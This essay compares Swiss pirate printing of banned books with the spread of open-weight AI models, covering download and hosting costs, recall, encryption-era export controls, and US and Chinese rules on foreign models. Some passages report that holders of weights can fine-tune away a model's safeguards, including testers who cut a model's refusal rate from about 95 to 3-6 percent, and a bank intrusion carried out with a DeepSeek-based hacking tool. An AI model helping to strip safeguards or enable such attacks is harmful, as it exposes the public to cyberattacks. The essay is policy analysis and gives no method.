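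A distilled model loses safeguards more easily than a pirated book lost a censor's cuts. A Swiss printer who copied a licensed Paris edition usually copied the cuts too. Anthropic's classifiers are separate from Fable 5, so a company that trains its own model on Fable 5's answers does not get the classifiers.

A pirate could reprint a book for decades from one copy, but a company that relies on distillation has to distill again whenever a better model appears. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who distilled too much would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

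## What changes when a copy costs nothing

Swiss pirate printers saved money by seldom paying authors, but they still had to set the type again and buy paper for every copy. Someone who copies a model's weights has neither expense. To judge how much this matters, we can compare the costs of making the first copy, making another, getting copies across the border, using them, and recalling them.

The examples here are a banned book of 20 sheets from Neuchâtel and two models, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is one of the largest models published. Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion, about a hundredth as many, and a compressed version runs on one good gaming computer.

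### Making the first copy and the next one

Before the STN could print a book, its workers spent weeks setting every page in type by hand. After that, much of the cost was paper. At the Swiss price of 8 livres for a ream of 500 sheets, the paper for a 20-sheet book cost a little over 6 sous, about a third of the 20 sous that a Swiss press charged for an ordinary book of that length. Paper for 1,000 copies cost 320 livres, or about half a year's pay for a typesetter. The STN probably paid somewhat less, because it used ordinary paper and that price was for good paper.

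Training a strong model costs far more than setting a book in type. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind them. Even DeepSeek's disputed figure of $5.6 million for training V3 equals 70 years of pay at $80,000 a year, while the STN's founders bought their first printing shop for five to seven years of a worker's pay.

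Fewer companies can currently make a strong model than could print a banned book. If Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all stopped publishing weights, replacing those companies would take much longer than replacing a Dutch printer of English Bibles.

Further copies of a model cost almost nothing. The developer uploads the file once to a site such as Hugging Face, and each download makes a new copy.

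### How long a download takes

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists the weights as 4-bit numbers. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights need 1.4 terabytes. The rest holds scaling factors and the parts that Moonshot keeps at higher precision.

Qwen3.8 27B takes up 55.56 gigabytes at full precision. *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4*, a version that stores most weights in 4 bits each, takes up about 21.

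A byte is eight bits, so the download time is eight times the file size in bytes divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

| Connection | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) | Qwen3.8 27B, compressed (21 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary household line (100 megabits a second) | 35 hours | 28 minutes |
| Fast household line (1 gigabit a second) | 3.5 hours | 3 minutes |
| Data-center line (10 gigabits a second) | 21 minutes | 17 seconds |

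Real downloads often take longer because the host may limit the speed, but someone with an ordinary internet connection could start downloading Kimi K3 on a Friday evening and have it by Sunday morning. It also fits on a 2-terabyte drive that a traveler could carry in a pocket.

A porter crossing the Jura with fifty pounds of sheets carried 60 to 75 copies of a 20-sheet book. Moving 1,000 copies took about fifteen porters, and the publisher paid for every load. One download of Kimi K3 can supply a whole country, because the first person to get it can copy it for everyone else.

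### What it takes to run a model

A smuggled book could be read without any equipment, but someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 still needs a machine that can run it. All the weights have to sit in fast memory, even though the model uses only 104 billion of them, about 4 percent, to produce each token.

The easiest way to run Kimi K3 is on eight of Nvidia's B300 data-center chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). vLLM is a free program for running models, and its developers updated it to run Kimi K3 when the weights were released. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. The weights fill two-thirds of that, and the rest holds the conversations the model is handling. Eight of the older B200 chips have 1.54 terabytes, slightly too little for the weights alone, so *Kimi K3 Is Here* lists sixteen B200s as the minimum.

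The compressed Qwen3.8 27B fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory.

The next table multiplies these chip counts by the median rents for November 2026 that Sarı collected from cloud companies for the *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The last row is based on Moonshot's advice, reported by Tom's Hardware, to serve the model on 64 or more chips.

| Setup | Rent per hour | Rent per year, running all the time |
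| --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed Qwen3.8 27B on one RTX 5090 | $0.72 | $6,300 |
| Kimi K3 on 8 B300s, reserved in advance | $40 | $350,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 8 B300s, on demand | $75 | $650,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 16 B200s, on demand | $128 | $1.1 million |
| Kimi K3 on 64 B300s, on demand | $596 | $5.2 million |

Even a customer who could afford the rent might have had to wait, because only 10 percent of the B300 listings in Sarı's index showed confirmed stock in early November.

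Large models become affordable when many requests share the same chips. Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, ran Kimi K3 on sixteen B200s and gave it 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens. The system produced 298 output tokens a second, or 1.07 million an hour. At $128 an hour, a million output tokens cost about $119, including the four million input tokens processed with them.

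Most of the seven companies that offered Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on the day of its release charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. The work in Lambda's test would cost $27 at those prices, less than a quarter of what it cost in the test. A large host can spread its chips over many customers, use faster setups than Lambda's and get better prices on chips. A customer who rents machines and leaves them idle at night would pay even more for the same work than Lambda's test suggests.

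Heavy use is expensive even at the hosts' prices. Airbnb's customer-service assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. If Airbnb ran it on Kimi K3 and every exchange were as long as those in Lambda's test, it would pay a host about $4,400 a day, or $1.6 million a year. (It actually uses customized versions of Qwen, and customer-service replies are probably much shorter.)

Moonshot takes advantage of the cost of running a large model. Its license requires companies that sell access to models, and that together with their affiliates had more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot can hope to enforce this because hosts are businesses that advertise. It would have little chance of collecting a fee from someone running a small model at home.

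### Compression and falling prices

Developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which saves memory but usually reduces quality somewhat. Kimi K3 can be compressed less than most models because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a version that averages fewer than 3 bits per weight, still takes up 929 gigabytes, about 60 percent of the original. Four B300s could just hold it, which would halve the rent.

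Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, offers versions of Kimi K3 down to 1 bit. A computer's ordinary memory and the memory on its graphics card both count toward the hardware requirements Unsloth lists. Ordinary memory is cheaper but much slower, so someone willing to wait for answers could run the model on one large server without data-center chips.

The newer chips that large models need have not become cheaper to rent. In Sarı's index, the median rent for the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because expensive newer chips such as the B300 were added to the group. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 also rose, while the median for older chips fell. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that one-year contract rents for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March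 2026.

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that the price of matching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. One reason is that newer small models can do what only large ones used to do. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests.

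If that still holds, the need for expensive hardware keeps a given ability away from home users for about a year, or somewhat more. Kimi K3 itself will not fit on a gaming card next year, but a smaller model that does similar work might.

Gomes argues that no single country is likely to contain open-weight models, because people can copy the weights across borders. That is convincing for Qwen3.8 27B, which one person can download in half an hour and run without help. It is only partly right for Kimi K3. A country would struggle to keep the file out, but most people there could use the model only through a host, which a regulator can find.

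| Cost | Banned book from Neuchâtel | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 27B, compressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First copy | Weeks of typesetting | Millions of dollars at least | Less than Kimi K3, but still a large company's budget |
| Another copy | About 6 sous of paper, plus printing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Crossing the border | Carriage, plus a smuggler's fee, for every bale | A weekend on a household line | Half an hour on a household line |
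| Use | The ability to read | $40 to $75 an hour, or a host's fee | Under $1 an hour, or a gaming card |
| Recall | The police could find some copies | Practically impossible | Practically impossible |

### No premium for illegality

In the earlier example, illegality accounted for at least two-fifths of a banned book's cost by the time it reached France. That kept banned books away from poorer readers and rewarded publishers who took risks, as Mallet did with Mirabeau's manuscript.

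A weight file is free whether or not a government has banned it. A ban would therefore not price anyone out of getting a copy, nor would it attract developers seeking the higher profits of an illegal market. Moonshot and Zhipu give models away to attract customers and investors, and they would have the same reasons without any American restriction.

A restriction could bring back a premium by raising the cost of running a large model. If a country's hosts had to stop offering Kimi K3, a company there could download the weights and rent its own chips. On the figures above, it would pay more than four times as much for the same work, and it would need engineers to keep the system running. Users of Qwen3.8 27B would pay nothing extra, because they don't need a host.

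### No consignment to seize

The French order of 1783 worked because books traveled in heavy crates, and a seizure could cause a publisher large losses, as the STN found at Dijon. If an official interrupts a download, no copy is lost and the user can start again.

Border officials would also find a model file hard to recognize. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a network operator can tell that a customer is receiving a lot of data from Hugging Face but cannot easily tell which model it is. A government can block the whole site, as China did in 2023, but Chinese users have kept getting models through mirror sites that copy its contents. In the United States, blocking Hugging Face would cut off American researchers from a site they use every day, mostly for legal work. Vergennes accepted a similar loss for French booksellers, and his officials gave up on the policy within about four years.

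### No recall

Recalling a book was difficult, but governments sometimes recovered some of the copies. Neuchâtel, for example, confiscated the copies it could find of Mirabeau's book attacking arrest by royal order.

A developer that regrets publishing weights can delete its own page, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2, but it cannot delete or repair the copies that others have downloaded. The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in June runs on the servers that handle every request, so every customer got the repair at once. If someone found a similar problem in Kimi K3, Moonshot could publish a better version, but nobody would have to use it.

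Delay is worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a developer that waits two weeks to learn more about a model can still publish it afterward but cannot undo a release. Zhipu lost little by waiting two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. A regulator who learns something new after the release can likewise do little about the weights.

The harm from a bad release shrinks with time, as it did after the LLaMA leak. The dangerous period lasts from release until defenders have adapted or stronger models are available to everyone, and it could be long if the model helps with something nobody can defend against.

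Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. Airbnb customized Qwen this way for its business, and others can use the same method to remove a model's safeguards. Changing a printed book took more work, because a printer had to set the altered pages again and then sell the new edition in competition with the old one.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer loses control of a model after publishing it, so the developer's decisions during training matter more. Safeguards that a company runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's classifiers, are not included in a weight file, but the model's capabilities are.

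Moonshot acted on this in October 2026, three months after British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for Kimi K3.

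The removal thus took away about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made on that test, and left it far better at hacking than the model it replaced. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as a successor to Kimi K3 that differs mainly in the later stages of training, where Moonshot used much more computing power on hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at finding and exploiting mistakes in programs. If so, a developer can limit hacking ability by leaving out data, but can't remove much of it without making the model worse at the coding work that customers want.

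Leaving data out of training still has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse. A model that never learned a skill won't gain it when someone removes its refusals, and adding the skill would take suitable data and enough hardware to train a model of nearly three trillion weights.

Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its new Kimi model as fears about AI-driven hacking were growing, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). An American license could have required this of an American developer, but not of Moonshot, which is in Beijing. American companies and hospitals are a little safer because Moonshot chose to do this, and its competitors may choose differently. Two months earlier, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills had grown faster than Zhipu expected.

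### Encryption software in the 1990s

Governments have already tried to control software that people could copy for free. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department license to export it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies did not want foreigners to have encryption that the agencies could not break.

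In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Friends posted it online and it soon spread abroad. Volunteers outside the United States took over much of the work and released the second version from Amsterdam and Auckland in 1992, with a cipher designed by researchers in Zurich. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

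Printed books were exempt from the controls. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a textbook containing encryption programs, but not a floppy disk with the same programs on it. Zimmermann's supporters used this exemption. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book in 1995. In 1997 his company printed the code of a later version in about 6,000 pages, and volunteers in Europe bought the books, scanned the pages and corrected the errors. More than 70 people spent over a thousand hours on it. This gave them a legal copy of a program that its makers could not legally have emailed to them.

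The STN's agents hid banned sheets among legal ones, but PGP's supporters didn't need to hide anything because the law treated paper and disks differently.

The controls affected companies more than they affected Zimmermann. Netscape sold a weaker version of its web browser abroad, with 40-bit encryption keys instead of 128-bit ones. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one of these keys in eight days using about 120 workstations. Millions of people outside the United States used the weaker browser even though PGP was free, because most people use whatever comes with their software. A control that is easy to get around may therefore still affect what most people do.

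The government gave up most of the controls in stages. It moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export ordinary products with keys of any length after one review. Programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government.

Easy copying was only one of the reasons the United States ended its export controls on encryption. American companies were losing sales, and a 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Online shops needed strong encryption to protect credit card numbers. Judges had also begun to treat source code as constitutionally protected speech, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. Foreign supply helped end the controls because companies and customers badly wanted encryption and would otherwise have bought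 it elsewhere.

Encryption is a weaker precedent for a model as large as Kimi K3. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer and protected a message there as well as it would have on a government's best machine, so nobody who had a copy needed a host. Kimi K3 is too large to run practically on an ordinary computer, so having a copy is not enough to use it.

Encryption software was also easier to recreate than a large open-weight model. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely alone, and any competent programmer could write an encryption program from published descriptions of the mathematics. Moonshot's papers are not enough to recreate Kimi K3, because the training takes millions of dollars of computing. Printing the weights in books, as was done with PGP's source code, would not work either, because they would fill about 400 million pages at 5,000 characters a page.

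Qwen3.8 27B is much more like PGP. It runs on computers many people already own, and a government would have to look inside their homes to stop them using it. But Alibaba had to train it, so volunteers could not produce its successor the way supporters of PGP produced its second version.

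## Rules aimed at foreign models

A government can do little about a copy of Qwen3.8 27B on a home computer. But most people get foreign models through companies that a government can find, such as download sites, hosting services and app stores. The developer also needs chips and a government that lets it publish. American officials and lawmakers have considered rules at nearly all of these points, but by December 2026 the rules in force covered little beyond government computers, a few apps and the supply of chips.

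### Downloading

The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (Hawley, 2025) was the harshest American proposal. This Senate bill would ban the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China. It never mentions weights or downloads, but its definitions include software and any copyrighted work that could contribute to AI capabilities. Under these definitions, an American who deliberately downloaded a Chinese research paper on training methods might also break the law.

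Under a bill proposed by Senator Hawley, anyone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, a fine of $1 million, or both, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the bill "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

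A download ban would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech and, to some extent, the right to receive it from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it. Lawyers disagree about whether a weight file is speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment generally does not protect distributing model weights. The encryption rulings of the 1990s protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, and people mainly use them to make a machine do something. He adds that the most famous of those rulings, which favored Bernstein, has no legal force because the appeals court withdrew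 it for a rehearing and the government settled before the rehearing took place. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, thinks limits on access to AI models raise the same speech problems as limits on encryption did.

Rozenshtein allows one exception. A rule that stopped people from using a model might violate their rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's machine code. In 2024 he could reply that most people used models through cloud services and didn't need the weights. A government that banned both downloading and hosting Chinese models could not rely on that reply, because Americans would have no lawful way to use them.

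Recent court decisions help both supporters and opponents of restrictions on models. In a February 2026 case about files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not shown its code to be expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). Showing that model weights are expressive would probably be difficult. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of proposals to license AI models, also concludes that the First Amendment may protect models to some degree without ruling out regulation.

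The government could also cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on TikTok, which upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. *Bigger than TikTok* points out that courts have upheld such laws without settling how far the speech rights of foreign-controlled companies extend. But the TikTok decision relied heavily on the data the app collected about Americans, and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends no data to China, so the government would need another reason, such as a security flaw in the model. According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairmen's report of November 2026 cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when requests mentioned politically sensitive topics. A ban on a particular model with a proven flaw would have a better chance in court than Hawley's bill, which would also cover harmless models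 and scientific papers.

Even a lawful ban would be hard to enforce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks quoted on Slashdot, that banning Chinese open models is "ultimately impossible" because anyone can get the weights online. The government could make them harder to find by ordering Hugging Face, an American company, to take down certain models, but people could still use ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China. Many wouldn't bother to switch, just as most people outside the United States used Netscape's browser with its weakened encryption when they could have had PGP.

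### Hosting and commercial use

A rule for hosts would matter most for models as large as Kimi K3, which few users can run themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) criticizes export controls that miss their aims and argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

In 2025 the White House considered a draft executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers over technology supply chains, and two other offices considered a public warning. Officials who feared the plans would harm innovation stopped all of them. The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived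 the plans, and by then Sriram Krishnan, an influential White House adviser, had left.

A liability rule could have much the same effect as a ban. A host can test a model, but nobody yet knows how to prove that trillions of weights contain no hidden behavior. The smugglers who insured books across the Jura could set a fee because seizures happened often enough for them to judge the risk, but cloud companies have no such experience with hidden flaws in models. Large hosts with other products to sell would probably drop Chinese models, while a small host with few assets might accept the risk.

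Whoever writes the rule would also have to decide what counts as hosting a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, to a version improved by an American startup, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. If the rule exempted private servers, large companies could rent chips and keep running Chinese models. If it exempted improved versions, a host could train a model slightly further and rename it.

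Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. In late July, the administration defended open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

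The testing framework finished in August did not apply to published open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that restricting Chinese models was a separate "access and procurement fight" that officials were still negotiating (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). When officials discussed the disclosure rule in November, they wanted to avoid new restrictions, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The hosting order had evidently not gone ahead.

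The Commerce Department has used its supply-chain powers against foreign software before. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus programs in the United States and, from that September, from updating them. Customers who kept the software faced no penalty, but antivirus programs need regular updates to catch new threats. After a similar ban, a downloaded model would keep working just as well without updates.

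### The Entity List and sanctions

Anyone who wants to supply American technology to a foreign organization on the Commerce Department's Entity List needs a license, which the government usually refuses. Commerce added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, saying that its AI research helped China's military modernize.

An Entity List designation restricts what a Chinese lab can buy. It doesn't stop Americans from downloading the lab's models, although Axios describes it as effectively cutting off American access to the lab. Seventeen months after Commerce listed Zhipu, the lab released GLM-5.2, and within a day hosts were selling access to it through an American marketplace. Zhipu had also gone public since the listing. The listing may have made chips harder for Zhipu to get, but its models kept improving.

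A listing can still deter a cautious company. A source told Axios that purchasing rules, public pressure and the threat of listing could get American companies to drop Chinese models without a formal ban.

Treasury sanctions would be much harsher, because they ban almost all dealings with a company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the summer that they were "on the table", according to Sharma. If Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large American host could not sign the separate agreement that Kimi K3's license requires, and would have to drop the model or break the license. Moonshot would also lose the American customers of its paid service, whose revenue has reportedly tripled since Kimi K3 came out.

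In 1988 Congress added an exception to the main American sanctions law that bars the president from using it to stop imports of books, films and other "informational materials". Federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers rest on the same law. If a court decided that a weight file was informational material, neither Commerce nor Treasury could use that law to ban a free download, though Treasury might still be able to stop payments.

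### Government purchasing

Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. A government that refuses to use a model does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or that its weights aren't speech. The annual defense act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Texas, New York and Virginia had banned DeepSeek from state devices early that year.

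Other proposals would extend these bans. The No Adversarial AI Act would keep Chinese AI out of all federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. The 12 recommendations in the House chairmen's November report include barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure, with few waivers, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen also want agencies to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

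The effect of a contractor rule would depend on its wording. A ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work would let a contractor keep using Qwen in the rest of its business. Congress wrote a broader rule for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in a 2018 law, which generally bars agencies from signing contracts with a company that uses Huawei equipment as a substantial part of any system, even one unrelated to its government work. A similar rule for Chinese models would force many large companies to choose between those models and federal contracts. Neither version would affect a small company with no government customers.

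The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China also use Huawei as their main warning about delay. A House committee called Huawei's equipment a threat in 2012, but rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment, and later had to provide another $3 billion. According to Sharma, the work was still unfinished after six years. In their foreword, the chairmen argue that models will be even harder to remove because they are harder to trace.

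That worry is fair for models nobody has recorded, but replacing a known model is much cheaper than replacing a radio mast. DoorDash expected its hardest case to take six months at most. The main difficulty is finding the models, so the chairmen's proposed list of the models inside a product may matter more than the ban itself.

The chairmen also want the government to use the products of American open-weight developers and to give those developers access to federal computing resources (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). In September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). France tried something similar in 1777, when it gave provincial printers a cheap license to reprint books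 that they and the Swiss had been pirating. The American plan could win back customers who care about price. It would not help a government keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, because nobody can recall an American open-weight model either.

### App stores and services

Outside the United States, most action against DeepSeek has concerned its app and website, under data-protection law. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

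DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's regulator. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025. It changed its privacy practices, and the app returned in April. In June Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which left the two companies to decide whether to remove it.

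These authorities were protecting users' data, and their methods suited that purpose. An Italian company could still run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, where its customers' data would stay in Italy. The orders may have encouraged this, but they did not limit what the models could do or who could use them.

The United States has also tried to restrict a foreign app through app stores. The TikTok law set fines of $5,000 per user for stores and hosts that kept distributing the app. Apple and Google complied at once, though the law did not penalize people who already had the app. According to *TikTok on the Clock*, TikTok was missing from American app stores for 26 days in early 2025, until the Trump administration delayed enforcement. A similar law could remove DeepSeek's app just as quickly, but most developers get model weights from download sites rather than app stores.

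### China's draft export controls

China could restrict its own developers' releases far more effectively than any foreign government could. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need a license to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

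Anything already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

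The exemption for published technology covers Kimi K3 and the other weights already online. A new model on the list would still need a license under the simplified process, and officials could refuse or delay it. A foreign government that wanted to keep a dangerous Chinese model offline might gain most by persuading Beijing to use this power.

In January 2025 the United States made a similar distinction in a rule that controlled exports of some advanced closed weights but, Gomes notes, excluded published ones. The government rescinded the rule that May.

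Beijing has reasons to allow most releases. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House chairmen. China's rules are also stricter about services for the Chinese public than about weights that foreigners download. Neuchâtel's censors made a similar distinction when they let the STN print Voltaire on condition that it sold no copies in the principality.

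### Remote use of American chips

The United States can also restrict a foreign developer's access to computing power. Chinese companies cannot freely import the best American chips, but they have been able to rent them in foreign data centers. The House Select Committee on the CCP attributes their dependence on foreign cloud computing to the weakness of China's own chipmaking.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the department is still collecting comments.

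In December the rule was too new to have slowed any release, but there is one estimate of its possible effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. With one major release a year instead of one every six months, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average, up from three. Its average lag behind closed models would therefore grow by about three months, even if each new release came as close to them as Kimi K3 did.

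This probably overstates the effect on users, who could switch to a newer model from Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. But the rule applies to all of these companies and could slow them all. Chinese chips may make up for some of the loss. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it came out. That shows they can run a finished model, which is easier than training a new one.

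Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer decide which country leads in AI. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) is more hopeful about controls at the right points in the supply chain. A three-month delay would help a hospital that is still fixing its software.

### If the host state closed its press

When a foreign government's complaint shut one offshore press, printers in another town could usually take over its customers. Open-weight models have fewer possible suppliers. If Beijing stopped all Chinese releases, Meta, Nvidia, the American startup Thinking Machines and France's Mistral could still publish models. But the best American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking that the House chairmen cite, behind six Chinese ones, so users would at first have to use weaker models.

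The loss would come gradually, because existing copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 would keep working. An American company that wanted cheap code could use them for a year or two before closed models became much better. A government worried about the hacking ability GLM-5.3 already has would gain nothing from stopping new releases now.

The result would also differ by country. Most new open-weight models would come from American companies, which American law can reach. To a regulator in France or India, those models would be as foreign as Chinese ones, and the United States would be the host state. It might prove no more reliable than China, since in June it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models with a single order.

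China would also give up influence if it stopped releasing open-weight models. Sharma argues that countries come to depend on the next release rather than on the weights they already have. This dependence gives Beijing a reason to keep releasing models while retaining the power to stop.

### Whom each measure reaches

The table ranks the measures by how many kinds of user they could reach, widest first. It leaves out sanctions by the Treasury, which has not yet sanctioned a Chinese AI developer over its open-weight models.

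| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Large firms | Small firms | Individuals with a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese export licenses | Draft, with advance registration | Future models | Future models | Future models |
| US rule on remote use of chips | In force | Later releases | Later releases | Later releases |
| US download ban | Proposed | Yes | Yes, but hard to enforce | In law, but rarely in practice |
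| Liability for hosts | Considered, not adopted | Partly, since they can run models themselves | Yes, for large models | No |
| Purchasing bans | In force for the Pentagon; wider bans proposed | Government contractors | Few | No |
| Entity List | In force for Zhipu | Only the cautious ones | Hardly | No |
| App and service blocks | Imposed in Italy and, briefly, South Korea | Hardly | Those using the app | No |

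Large companies are the easiest to influence. They have lawyers, government contracts and a reputation to protect, so a purchasing rule or a hint of future sanctions may be enough to steer them away from foreign models. Small firms have less to lose from a government's disapproval. Most cannot afford to run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so a hosting rule would affect them more than it would affect large companies. Neither rule would stop a small firm from running Qwen3.8 27B on a gaming graphics card.

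Only the controls on chips and releases would affect individuals much, and only by delaying or withholding the next model. Anyone who already has a copy of an existing model can remove its safeguards. According to the House report, testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model on harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

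In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House chairmen, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea had made DeepSeek fix its app's privacy practices the year before.

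## Does the precedent show that national AI licensing fails?

The attack on South Korea's banks would not have surprised many opponents of AI restrictions. They think that if one country licenses AI on its own, its people will get much the same thing from abroad, as French readers did. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Supply: when a state restricts something its people want, producers abroad will provide it.
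2. Border: the state cannot keep the thing out at a price it is willing to pay.
3. Substitute: what arrives is close to what the license holds back.
4. Harm: a license that people can get around hurts domestic makers more than it protects anyone.

The argument's conclusion is that national licensing fails. Hardly anyone writing about AI states all four premises, and some people who accept most of them still support licensing.

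### Who argues this way

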